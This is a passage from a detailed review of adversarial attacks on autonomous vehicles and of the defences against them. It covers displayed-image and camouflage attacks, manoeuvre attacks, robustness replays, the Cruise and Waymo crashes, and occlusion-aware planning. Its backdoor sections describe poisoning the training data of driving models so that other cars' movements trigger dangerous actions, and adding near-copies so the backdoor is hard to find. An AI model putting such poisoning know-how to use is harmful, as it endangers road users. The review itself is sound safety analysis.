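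The researchers then fed the false movements they had measured into Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. When the car ahead seemed to move aside, the victim car crashed in about 72% of runs. The rate of needless emergency stops is less clear, because the results section gives 82.9% and the abstract 96.3%. Neither failure occurred without the attack. The scenes included randomly placed pedestrians, but the researchers do not report whether the victim car hit any of them. They describe crashes with the attacker's own car, and ACERO's constraints would forbid such crashes.

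At 10 km/h the attack often failed to cause a crash, because the false movement ended before the victim car reached the attacker car. When Apollo combined camera and LiDAR data with the camera as the main sensor, the attack worked 76.8% of the time, but when LiDAR was the main sensor, the LiDAR data could often correct the error.

The attacker's driving contributes little except putting the monitor in the right place, and the attack may not need a monitor. The 2024 version of *ControlLoc*, by Ma, Wang and colleagues, reported 77.5% success with printed patches on a real car, in a smaller set of tests. But the 2025 version states that printed patches cannot meet the attack's requirements, because the image has to change.

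#### Camouflage that changes with the viewing angle

A printed pattern can also produce a changing image if the victim car sees it from a changing angle. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this to design a fixed pattern for a car's bodywork. They designed it to make the error grow as the angle changed, whereas patches are usually meant to work equally well from every angle.

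They rendered the patterns onto cars in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, and examined three consecutive frames. The pattern shifted the detected position by an average of 12 centimetres in the first frame, 29 in the second and 52 in the third, across three detectors and two types of car. If the frames were half a second apart, as labelled frames in nuScenes are, this would look like a sideways drift of about 0.4 metres per second. The victim car's software could easily classify this as the start of a lane change.

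In scenes that were not used to design the pattern, the planner braked hard 55% of the time with one set of tracking, prediction and planning software and 62% with another. The study's highest success rate, 87.5%, comes from only eight scenes with vans, which the researchers used both to design the pattern and to test it.

The changing angle seems to matter. When Ju and colleagues stopped selecting scenes with a large change of angle, the rate of hard braking fell from 57.5% to 35% with one set of software and from 65% to 52% with the other.

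The attacker car can be parked or moving, as long as the two cars move relative to each other. The pattern turns the resulting change in view into a false drift. The attacker therefore doesn't need a screen or skilled driving, but does need to know which detector the victim car uses. A pattern computed for one detector shifted the position by at most 13 centimetres on another.

Nobody has printed one of these patterns and put it on a real car. In recorded drives, the victim car could not actually brake. The study measured hard braking, not harm to pedestrians.

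### Movements that set off a hidden fault

An attacker can also tamper with the victim car's training data long before the two cars meet. This can create a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave only when it encounters a particular signal, called the trigger. In a trajectory-triggered backdoor, the trigger is a pattern of movement by other cars.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, assume that the attacker works for an outside company that labels training data. The attacker adds examples in which nearby cars make a certain combination of moves, such as passing the victim car on both sides at once. In these examples, the victim car responds with a dangerous action, such as a sudden left turn, and the attacker changes the recorded reward so that the action seems correct. A program trained on the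 data learns to respond to those moves with the dangerous action. To trigger it later, the attacker only has to arrange for cars to make the same moves on the road.

At first, movements similar to the trigger also set off the fault, and the car failed to complete 78% to 100% of its journeys. The researchers then added examples of similar movements in which the car drove correctly. This reduced the failure rate for similar movements to 13% or less, which makes the backdoor much harder to discover by accident.

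They tested the attack in the MetaDrive simulator on three levels of difficulty. With the simplest trigger, the affected car never completed its journey. With two more complicated triggers, it failed 56% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, it failed on up to 34% of journeys, compared with up to 23% for a program trained on clean data. The near-copies, which serve as a control, show that nearby cars alone did not cause most of the failures.

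The attacker needs a lot of access to do this. The researchers poisoned about 10% of the training data and added the same number of near-copies. The simulator gave the driving program the positions of nearby vehicles, so the program did not have to detect them. The researchers counted an uncompleted journey as a failure, so the results do not show how often the car would hit a pedestrian.

Smoothing the recorded movements before training reduced the failure rate from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the dangerous action was sudden braking, but did not help when it was a left turn. Limiting the influence of unusual training examples did not reduce the failure rate for either action.

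#### How this differs from attacking an untampered car

ACERO looks for mistakes that the victim car's software already makes. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the dangerous mistake through tampering and uses a driving manoeuvre as the signal that triggers it, so the driving determines only when the mistake happens.

The movement therefore does not need to block the victim car's view, confuse its tracker or pose any threat. *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023) found that even a car behind the target vehicle could trigger the backdoor, although it should have no effect on what that vehicle does next. In *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), the trigger is closer to an ordinary manoeuvre attack. The attacker car's own recent path makes the model mispredict where that car will go, for example when it is about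 to turn towards the victim car.

A search like ACERO's would probably struggle to find a well-hidden backdoor. ACERO relies on the robustness score falling as the attacker car gets closer to a harmful manoeuvre, but the extra training examples teach the victim car to drive normally when a movement is almost the trigger. The score would therefore barely fall until the attacker cars happened to make exactly the right moves.

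## Would these attacks work on a real road?

Song and colleagues replayed some of their manoeuvres in the simulator with different weather or slightly inaccurate driving, to see whether the attacks might work on real roads. Roughly a quarter to a third of the replays still made the victim car fail. The replays left out automatic emergency braking (AEB) and much else that matters on a real road. Two robotaxi crashes resemble parts of a manoeuvre attack, but both seem to have been accidents.

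### Replays in different weather

The researchers picked one manoeuvre at random from each of the 28 groups and repeated its exact commands under 14 of CARLA's preset weather conditions. The presets range from clear skies to heavy rain, at noon and at sunset, but none is at night. The manoeuvres succeeded in 36.8% of replays against openpilot and 22.9% against Autoware, though the results varied a lot between missions.

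| Mission | Manoeuvres replayed | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
| StayLane | 5 | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| FollowCar | 8 | 42 of 112 (38%) |
| ReactSO (static obstacles) | 3 | 18 of 42 (43%) |
| ReactLC (cut-ins) | 4 | 2 of 56 (4%) |
| ReactEV (oncoming vehicles) | 5 | 15 of 70 (21%) |
| ReactMO (pedestrians, cyclists, animals) | 3 | 13 of 42 (31%) |

The three manoeuvres from the pedestrian mission worked in six, four and three of the 14 conditions. The one that worked in six probably comes from the group that used only trucks as attacking vehicles. Six is fewer than one might expect, because a large vehicle blocks the view in any weather.

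Rain and sunset made the manoeuvres slightly less successful. Song and colleagues report a success rate of 21.4% in rain and 29.1% in dry conditions, but these figures can't both be right, because the overall rate was 29.3%, higher than either. In the driving logs, the attacker car crashed into other vehicles more often in rain and at sunset, which counts as a failed attack. CARLA's weather settings normally change how a scene looks, not how well tyres grip, so the victim car probably drove a little differently while the attacker car kept following its old commands and hit another vehicle.

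Four of the manoeuvres failed in all 14 conditions. The researchers say they found these four in weather drawn at random from real data, which the presets may not match. But if they numbered the groups for every mission in the same order as for lane-keeping, three of the four came from the simple setting, which used CARLA's default weather. Weather would then be a poor explanation, and the replays may instead have failed because the simulator does not run exactly the same way twice.

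### Replays with driving errors

A human driver could not copy a list of commands perfectly, so Song and colleagues imitated this by randomly changing each throttle, brake and steering value by up to 5%. For example, a throttle setting of 0.40 could become anything from 0.38 to 0.42. They replayed one manoeuvre from each group 10 times. The attacks succeeded in 25.4% of replays against openpilot and 26.7% against Autoware, or 73 of 280 in total. They do not give separate results for the pedestrian mission.

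The researchers conclude that a human driver who can't follow the path precisely could still carry out these attacks. This is optimistic about the attacker's chances. They do not cite any measurement of how accurately people reproduce pedal and steering inputs, and an error of only 5% seems very accurate for someone driving from memory in traffic. People also start movements too early, too late or from the wrong position, but the test didn't vary timing or position. In the cut-in mission, about 70% of the successful attacks in the simple setting started from gaps within a range of only five metres.

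A real attacker, however, could watch the victim car and correct mistakes, whereas these replays followed a fixed list of commands. An automated attacker car that kept adjusting its driving might succeed more often than the replays did.

Both tests also lack a baseline, because the researchers do not report how often a manoeuvre succeeded when they replayed it with the same weather and no errors. If an unchanged replay worked only 30% of the time because of random variation in the simulator, a 26% success rate with driving errors would mean that the errors hardly matter. If an unchanged replay always worked, the same 26% would mean that small errors ruin most attacks.

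### What the replays leave out

Each replay kept the same traffic and road and changed only the weather or the attacker's commands. On a real street, another car might pull into the gap the attacker car needs, or a red light might make the victim car arrive two seconds late.

The replays also do not test how a pedestrian would respond. A real person who sees a truck and a car approaching might wait, step back or run. Any of these could prevent the collision, though running could also cause one. The attacker would have to predict the pedestrian's behaviour as well as the victim car's.

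Song and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make success more likely by matching the simulation to the time of day, the type of road, the victim car's model and its driving software. The software is the hardest of these to match, because robotaxi companies keep theirs secret. The researchers never saw the same manoeuvre cause a collision under both openpilot and Autoware. This is only weak evidence that manoeuvres do not transfer easily between programs, because the two were tested on different missions.

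The tested software is also out of date. Openpilot 0.8.6 dates from 2021, and Autoware 1.14.0 belongs to a code base that its developers have since replaced. Newer versions may have fixed the tracking failure that Song and colleagues found with pedestrians and cyclists, or may have new faults. Replaying the 28 manoeuvres on current versions would show how many still work, but a fair test would also require repeating the search, since it might find different ones. The researchers reported their results to the developers of both programs and sent a technical report to several companies, including Waymo and Cruise.

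They also argue that extra sensors could prevent attacks that block the victim car's view, because it is harder to block front and side cameras at once. Extra sensors would help openpilot most, as it drove with only a camera in these tests. Autoware, the system that hit the pedestrians, already had LiDAR and radar as well as a camera. A truck can block all of these sensors at once, although a side camera a metre from the front one might see a person behind the truck slightly sooner.

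### Would automatic emergency braking prevent the collision?

AEB would probably have prevented some of the 29 collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, and made others less severe. Song and colleagues accept that some of their collisions might not happen in a car with AEB, but give three reasons why it would not stop them all:

- Test protocols require manufacturers to test only forward collisions, so AEB may not prevent collisions from the side.
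- AEB often fails to detect pedestrians and cyclists, especially at night.
- Sudden braking may cause the car behind to hit the victim car.

Only the point about detection explains why a car with automatic emergency braking might still hit a pedestrian in front of it. A rear-end collision is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

The evidence for these points is also rather thin. The 2017 test protocol that the researchers cite from Euro NCAP, Europe's safety-rating programme, covers only collisions between cars. Euro NCAP had separate tests for pedestrians by then, including one in which a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The researchers cite a law firm's web page about faulty Nissan systems for the claim that AEB often misses pedestrians, and a 2019 test by the American Automobile Association for the claim that it performs poorly at night.

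The 2019 test is more relevant than the paper suggests. Four cars drove at 20 mph (32 km/h) towards a child dummy that darted out from between two parked cars, and they hit the dummy in 89% of runs. Those were cars of that time, and regulators have since set a higher standard. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires automatic emergency braking on new light vehicles to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and one of its tests uses a running child dummy initially hidden by parked vehicles. As issued, the rule was due to apply from September 2029, so cars without this ability will remain on the road for many years.

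How much AEB can help depends on when it detects the person. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 36 km/h needs half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Suppose its AEB reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 9 metres per second squared, which is possible on a dry road.

| Distance at which the person comes into view | Without AEB | With AEB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | Hits the person at 23 km/h | Stops 1.4 m short |
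| 8 m | Hits the person at 29 km/h | Hits the person at 11 km/h |
| 5 m | Hits the person at 36 km/h | Hits the person at 29 km/h |

These numbers are invented, but they show that AEB can make a large difference even when another vehicle hides the pedestrian until quite late. An attacker would have to block the view for longer or choose a faster road.

AEB could help even more where the view was clear but the driving software failed to track the person, because a separate system with its own detector might well detect someone the main software had missed. If Autoware's tracker caused most of the pedestrian collisions, as Song and colleagues suggest in one part of their study, the lack of AEB may have inflated the results considerably.

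### The 2023 crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and dragged her. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's investigation and a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired.

The two cars had set off side by side from a traffic light. The pedestrian entered the crosswalk ahead of them against a "Do Not Walk" signal, crossed the robotaxi's lane, and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking.

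| Time before the robotaxi hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| 4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane |
| 2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at about 35 km/h |
| 0.78 s | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi is 6.6 m from the point of impact |
| 0.25 s | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits her at about 30 km/h |

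The robotaxi had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit the pedestrian. It stopped, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres.

This crash was not a manoeuvre attack. Police found the Nissan driver, who fled, most at fault, but nothing in the published investigation suggests that the driver was trying to make the robotaxi fail. ACERO's constraints also rule out this manoeuvre, because the attacker car may not hit anyone.

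Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian. She landed in its lane at that moment, so the software had no time to detect her and decide what to do before it had to brake. Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that an immediate response would still have avoided the impact, but this is true only if the robotaxi had started braking the instant she landed.

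Koopman's stronger argument is about what the robotaxi did earlier. It had tracked the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her, and its camera recorded that collision. Its software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other. The robotaxi then did not slow down, lost track of her intermittently, and sped up slightly.

Exponent concludes that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. At its later average braking rate, it needed about 7 metres to stop. Even with a full second to react, it would have stopped about 8 metres short of that point.

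A human driver might not have done any better. Exponent estimates that people take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, plus just over a second to brake to a halt. The total is slightly longer than the 2.9 seconds available. But some drivers would have slowed down as soon as they saw someone stranded in the next lane.

The crash shows that another car can put a person in front of a robotaxi too late for it to stop, and that software can miss a danger developing between two other road users. It does not show that anyone could cause such a crash on purpose without hitting the pedestrian themselves.

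It also led to a wider review. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the notice that closed its investigation, Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts between its cars and pedestrians. Five of these ended in a collision, although the car tried to avoid the pedestrian each time, and three caused an injury. Cruise has since stopped operating. The figures do not give the risk per journey. The three injuries also seem to conflict with the investigation that Cruise published, which calls the October crash the company's first pedestrian injury in over five million miles, though the other two may have happened later.

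### The 2026 crash in Santa Monica

A more recent crash is closer to what ACERO found, because a vehicle hid the person. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) says she ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police said she was outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

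Waymo says its car braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before it hit the child. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company uses its own model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

If the car and the imagined human brake equally hard, at 7 metres per second squared, this difference means the car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner, which is plausible for a computer. But the comparison assumes the human would also have approached at 17 mph, and a careful driver might have gone more slowly past double-parked cars outside a school at drop-off time.

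A small difference in speed could have mattered a lot. Over a given distance, constant braking reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. If the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, it could have stopped completely in the same distance from

$$\sqrt{17^2 - 6^2} \approx 16 \text{ mph}$$

This estimate is rough, because Waymo's figures are approximate and the girl would have been in a slightly different place when a slower car arrived, but it suggests that approaching 1 or 2 mph more slowly might have prevented the collision. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably above a 15 mph school-zone limit moments before the crash.

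NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given the school and the children nearby, and whether it obeyed speed limits. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is also investigating. It had not determined the probable cause when it published preliminary findings in March 2026.

The crash shows that blocked vision is a danger for a commercial robotaxi with cameras, LiDAR and radar, as well as for old software in a simulator. Nobody has suggested that the SUV's driver was trying to cause a crash, but an attacker could create the same danger on purpose just by stopping a vehicle where it blocks the robotaxi's view. They would still need someone to step out at the right moment.

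The Waymo car behaved better after the impact than the Cruise car, which had started moving again by itself within a tenth of a second. The Waymo car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane, according to the NTSB's account in the Santa Monica Lookout. A remote worker called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

Being cautious beforehand can also help when another driver hits someone. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and threw the bicycle into a Waymo car. The Waymo had already stopped because the other car had pulled out into the road. This comes from Waymo's own crash report, which The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces. The cyclist was seriously injured, but the Waymo did not run them over.

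### Drivers who provoke robotaxis

Some people have driven aggressively around self-driving cars on purpose. In December 2018, the New York Times reported that police in Chandler, Arizona, had warned a man after several reports that he had tried to run Waymo vans off the road with his Jeep. In one case, he drove head-on towards a van until it stopped abruptly. His wife told the newspaper that he found it entertaining to brake hard in front of the vans.

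These incidents show that some drivers are willing to provoke an automated car and that it can be easy to make one stop, but not that such a driver can make the car hit a pedestrian. The driving was also openly hostile, and heading straight for an oncoming van would break ACERO's rule about staying on the correct side of the road.

A driver who kept to ACERO's constraints would be much harder to notice. If such an attack succeeded, the crash report would probably describe a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a truck, and investigators might have no reason to ask why the truck was there. So a lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

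## What protects a car against hostile driving?

A defence works only if it addresses the failure that the attacker exploits. A car that cannot see a pedestrian needs to slow down or get the information from another source, while a car that predicts the wrong path needs a better prediction model. Researchers have tested several such defences in simulation, but none of the studies below tested its defence against an attacker car manoeuvring to make the victim car hit a pedestrian.

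Filters designed for patch attacks, like the one that did little against JackZebra, don't help against manoeuvre attacks. The camera records an ordinary truck on an ordinary street, so there is no computed image for a filter to remove.

### Getting a better view

Combining several types of sensor helps a car detect people who are partly hidden. It does not work for people who are completely hidden, as Zou, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *V2V-based Collision-avoidance Decision Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles Interacting with Fully Occluded Pedestrians*. Better-placed sensors give the car only a little more time, because a wide truck can block them all.

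The car can also improve its view by moving. Some planners move the car sideways within its lane or into another lane to see past an obstruction. Dropping back also helps, because a truck further ahead hides less of the road and the car has more room to stop. However, an attacker could slow down again, and the victim car would have to keep dropping back.

### Driving slowly enough to stop

If the car cannot get a better view, it can drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. With speed *v*, reaction time *t<sub>r</sub>*, braking *a* and visible distance *d*, this requires

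$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

Solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed:

$$v_{\max} = a\left(\sqrt{t_r^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - t_r\right)$$

The car in the earlier example reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If it can see 10 metres ahead, its highest safe speed is 8.4 metres per second, or 30 km/h.

This rule is too strict when the hidden area is beside the car's path. As the car draws level with a parked truck, the distance to the place where someone could step out falls to zero, so the car could never pass. In practice it can pass because the person needs time to reach its path. If they start a distance *g* from the path and move at speed *u*, they take *g*/*u* seconds. The worst case is a car that would arrive at the same moment as the person, which means it is *vg*/*u* away when they appear. It can stop within that distance if

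$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{g}{u} - t_r\right)$$

This table gives the limits for a child who appears 1.5 metres from the car's path. The second car has the faster reaction and stronger brakes from the emergency-braking example.

| Child's speed | Car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² | Car that reacts in 0.3 s and brakes at 9 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h (walking) | 25 km/h | 51 km/h |
| 10 km/h (running) | 2 km/h | 16 km/h |

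The child could still run into the side of the car, and a narrower gap would lower all four limits. If the gap is half a metre, the first car has no safe speed even if the child is walking. An attacker car could create such a gap by driving close beside the victim car.

The safe speed therefore depends mainly on what the designers assume about hidden people. In *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023) develop a more detailed speed limit for passing parked vehicles. They find that a car would have to slow down dramatically even without worst-case assumptions. Most human drivers, including careful ones, do not drive that slowly past every parked van, and a car that did would hold up traffic. They accept this, but argue that choosing a higher speed also means choosing how much risk pedestrians should bear. They want society to debate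 these assumptions openly instead of leaving them to developers.

### Planners that expect hidden people

A planner can also weigh the risk of a hidden person against the need to make progress. In *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023), van der Ploeg, Nyberg and colleagues divide the area around the car into a grid and mark the cells that a hidden road user could reach in the next few seconds. Each marked cell adds a penalty that is highest at the cell and fades with distance. The planner chooses the path with the lowest total penalty, which also includes penalties for visible objects and for failing to make progress.

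The researchers compared this planner with one that ignored hidden road users, in three simulated scenes at speeds of up to 18 km/h. In one scene, a pedestrian walked out from between parked cars. With this planner, the car had already cut its speed by 65% when it detected the pedestrian 6.5 metres away. With the other planner, the car was still travelling at its original speed when it detected the pedestrian 5 metres away, and it swerved past with 30 centimetres to spare.

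In the scene most like a manoeuvre attack, a moving truck hid a motorcycle at a junction. The car using the new planner stopped and waited. The car using the ordinary planner detected the motorcycle only when it was 1.6 metres away, and crashed into it.

The test conditions favoured the new planner. It used 0.84 metres per second as the maximum speed of a hidden pedestrian, which was exactly how fast the simulated pedestrian walked. A running child would have exceeded that speed. The planner also had information about where pedestrians might come from.

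Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) let the designer set an acceptable level of risk in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*. Their program first simulates many approaches to a crossing from different distances and at different speeds, with pedestrians appearing at random from behind a parked truck. It records the share of runs that end safely. While driving, the car looks up this probability, Ψ, for its current position and speed. If Ψ is below the target, the controller chooses the smallest change to the car's planned acceleration that satisfies

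$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge 0.2\,(\Psi_{\text{target}} - \Psi)$$

For example, if the target is 90% and the current probability is 80%, the probability must rise by at least 2 percentage points per second.

The researchers tested the method in CARLA, with 50 runs for each starting position and speed. They compared it with a controller that braked whenever there was any risk of a hidden pedestrian, and with TransFuser, a program that learned to drive from data.

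| Starting distance and speed | New method | Braking at any risk | TransFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m, 2 m/s | 98% safe, 27 s | 100% safe, 55 s | 53% safe, 34 s |
| 120 m, 6 m/s | 98% safe, 24 s | 98% safe, 31 s | 70% safe, 19 s |
| 60 m, 2 m/s | 100% safe, 11 s | 98% safe, 23 s | 80% safe, 8 s |

The new method was about as safe as braking whenever there was any risk, and took half to three quarters as long. The first setting is less informative than the others, because a simple cruise controller that ignored hidden pedestrians also avoided every collision there. The safety targets were only 90% or 95%, which could allow a collision in one out of every ten or twenty crossings. A real car would need a far stricter target, which would make it slower.

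The method has a more basic weakness against a hostile driver, because it calculates probabilities as if pedestrians appeared at random. An attacker would wait until someone was about to cross before blocking the car's view, so a person would be much more likely to step out than the car calculates. A planner that prepares for the worst case doesn't have this weakness, so its extra caution is more useful against an attacker than in ordinary traffic.

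### Warnings from other vehicles

The victim car might not need to see the pedestrian if another vehicle can alert it. Zou and colleagues simulated a four-lane road on which a car in the right-hand lane detects a pedestrian but hides them from an automated car in the next lane. The first car sends the pedestrian's position and velocity by radio to the automated car, which calculates the time to collision (TTC) and starts braking if the TTC is under 10 seconds. It brakes harder as the TTC gets shorter, using 40% of its full braking pressure at 6 seconds, for example.

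The researchers tested 13 speeds from 10 to 70 mph (16 to 113 km/h). With the warnings, the car never hit the pedestrian. Without them, it hit the pedestrian at every speed except 10 mph. When the car first had data on the pedestrian, the average time to collision was 8.6 seconds with a warning and 0.07 seconds without one.

The researchers timed the pedestrian's crossing so that the car would hit them unless it slowed down, and they assumed that all sensors worked correctly. The car without warnings also took no precautions near the hidden area. The results therefore show how valuable a timely warning can be, but a car that already drives cautiously would benefit less.

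In a manoeuvre attack, the attacker's own vehicle hides the pedestrian, and the attacker would not send a warning. The victim car would need a warning from another vehicle, a roadside sensor or the pedestrian's phone. Zou and colleagues note that most roadside systems are at junctions, whereas 73% of US pedestrian crashes happen elsewhere. Children and older people, who are among the most vulnerable pedestrians, may not carry a suitable phone.

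An attacker could also send false information. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* considers an attacker whose car is a legitimate member of the network, so checking the sender's identity does not help. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a nearby vehicle by up to half a metre at a time, and the tracking and prediction modules turn these small errors into a false movement. Existing defences detected no more than about 13% of these attacks.

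One proposed defence focuses on objects close to the car's planned path. It compares the shared detection of each object with the car's own. If the two disagree, it compares the data that each vehicle sent about the small area around the object. When set to raise a false alarm in 5% of normal cases, it detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated data and about half in real data.

An accurate warning about a hidden pedestrian would be hard to check this way, because it always conflicts with the car's own sensor data. A sensible precaution would be to let shared data slow the car down but never let a report of a clear road speed it up. False messages could then cause needless braking, but they could not make the car ignore a danger it would otherwise have prepared for.

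### Making predictions harder to manipulate

Slowing down near hidden areas does not correct a wrong forecast for a vehicle in plain view. Zhang and colleagues attacked prediction models with misleading paths and noticed that the vehicle's acceleration changed unusually often along them, which suggested two defences. One was to train the model on paths with random wobbles added, so that it would learn not to overreact to them. The other was to smooth each path by averaging nearby positions, either during both training and driving or only during driving.

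| Defence | Prediction error under attack | Prediction error in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Wobbles and smoothing from training onwards | Down 26% | Up 11% |
| Smoothing every path while driving | Down 13% | Up 28% |
| Smoothing only suspicious paths while driving | Down 12% | Up 6% |

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew about the defence and could adapt to it, which makes these results more credible. In their false lane change example, the defence applied from training onwards reduced the victim car's braking from 12 to 6 metres per second squared, which is still firm braking for a lane change that was not happening.

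The defence in the last row flags paths whose acceleration varies a lot. It flagged 88% of hostile paths but also 27% of normal ones. If one path in 1,000 were hostile, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct. That many false alarms would be tolerable if an alarm only triggers some smoothing, but not if it makes the car stop or call the police.

Smoothing also hides real changes in movement. A pedestrian who suddenly steps off the kerb has an abrupt path too, and averaging their new positions with earlier ones would probably delay the car's response. Smoothing also cannot fix the error when a tracker mixes up two people, because the path already combines parts of both people's movements.

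Developers can also train a model directly on attacks. Zhang and colleagues rejected this because it would take a lot of computation and might protect against only one type of attack. But in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Cao, Xu and colleagues combined such training with altered driving data, which improved predictions under attack by 46% and made normal predictions only 3% worse. When they connected the model to a planner, the car had significantly fewer collisions and drove off the road less often. These percentages are not directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' because the studies used different attacks and training methods.

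The attacks used in training need to be ones a car could carry out. Schumann and colleagues found in tests that some published attacks involve impossible accelerations. A model that learns to resist those may not be any safer on the road.

### Training the whole driver

Newer methods train the complete driving program against hostile cars. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2025) do this in *LLM-attacker*. A language model writes a short program that selects which cars in a recorded traffic scene should attack. A forecasting model suggests possible paths for those cars, and the system picks the ones most likely to cause a collision. As the driving program improves, the system updates the attacks. Mathematically, the goal is

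$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f}\; J(\pi, f)$$

where *J* is the driving program's reward, *π* is its way of driving and *f* is the behaviour of the hostile traffic. The attackers try to make the reward as low as possible, and the driving program learns to make it as high as possible despite them.

The researchers trained the program on 385 scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic, with and without hostile versions of them. They then tested it in the MetaDrive simulator on 100 other scenes. The table shows how often it crashed into another vehicle.

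| Training scenes | Normal traffic | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 22.6% | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| With one attacker added | 13.3% | 22.8% | 29.9% |
| With two attackers added | 8.8% | 18.0% | 23.8% |

Training the driving program against two attackers roughly halved its crash rate under attack and reduced it even more in normal traffic. The program still completed about 75% of the average route in normal traffic, almost the same as before the training, so it did not avoid crashes simply by driving less.

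Even the best version crashed in nearly one in eleven normal scenes, so it was a weak driver by the standards of a commercial robotaxi. The test attackers were also chosen the same way as the training attackers, which gave the trained program an advantage. The attackers could hit the car under test themselves and did not have to obey traffic laws. A program that learns to dodge such cars may not have learned to look out for a pedestrian behind one.

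This kind of training may be particularly useful for end-to-end planners, which use a single trained system to turn camera images into a driving path. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) cites an estimate that dangerous interactions make up less than 0.03% of real driving time, so ordinary training data contains very few of them. In *Driving in Corner Case* (2025), two end-to-end planners, UniAD and VAD, performed much worse in closed-loop simulation when the surrounding cars were hostile.

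Better predictions do not always make a planner safer. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turned ordinary recordings into realistic near-collisions and trained two end-to-end planners on them. One of them, UniAD, planned substantially better paths on recorded scenes but became only modestly safer in closed-loop simulation. A manufacturer that tested the training only on recordings could greatly overestimate the benefit.

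### Safer settings and formal rules

Some planning errors are much simpler to fix. In one of ACERO's attacks on Autoware, changing one default setting prevented the crash. Developers could use a search like ACERO's to check the default settings before each release, and then replay every manoeuvre that had succeeded against earlier versions.

Formal rules are meant to prevent planning errors more generally. The best known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye framework that Xiao and colleagues used as one of their checks. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines the safe distances in RSS and how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. RSS also requires the car to avoid a collision that someone else is causing, if it can do so without causing another.

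RSS lets a car assume that the vehicle ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, so the car does not have to prepare for everything that might be hidden. Without this assumption, it would always have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary car hidden by the vehicle ahead. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), braking at 10 metres per second squared, that would mean a gap of at least 45 metres, which the designers consider incompatible with normal motorway driving.

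An attacker can break that assumption by driving towards a stationary obstacle and swerving away at the last moment. The car behind may then not have enough room to avoid the obstacle. The RSS paper acknowledges that nobody may be clearly responsible for such a collision.

RSS similarly allows a car to assume that someone hidden behind a parked car will not jump into the road. Graubohm and colleagues find RSS contradictory on this point. Its designers dismiss preparing for a person behind every obstruction as too defensive, but they also set strict conditions for clearing the car of responsibility if it hits someone. The car must stop accelerating as soon as the person becomes visible, and its average speed from then until the collision must be lower than the person's.

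If the person walks at 5 km/h, the car must average less than 5 km/h. A car that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its starting speed, so it would have to approach at less than about 10 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues reach a similar figure. They also point out that RSS is mainly designed to establish that the car is not responsible for a collision, which is different from keeping the risk to pedestrians low.

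Following RSS does not guarantee that a car will avoid a pedestrian, because an attacker deliberately creates the situations that the rules treat as unreasonable. The rules leave these situations out because traffic would barely move if every car prepared for every possible danger. The exact limits are adjustable, so a designer could choose more cautious assumptions near schools and crossings.

### When caution becomes a weakness

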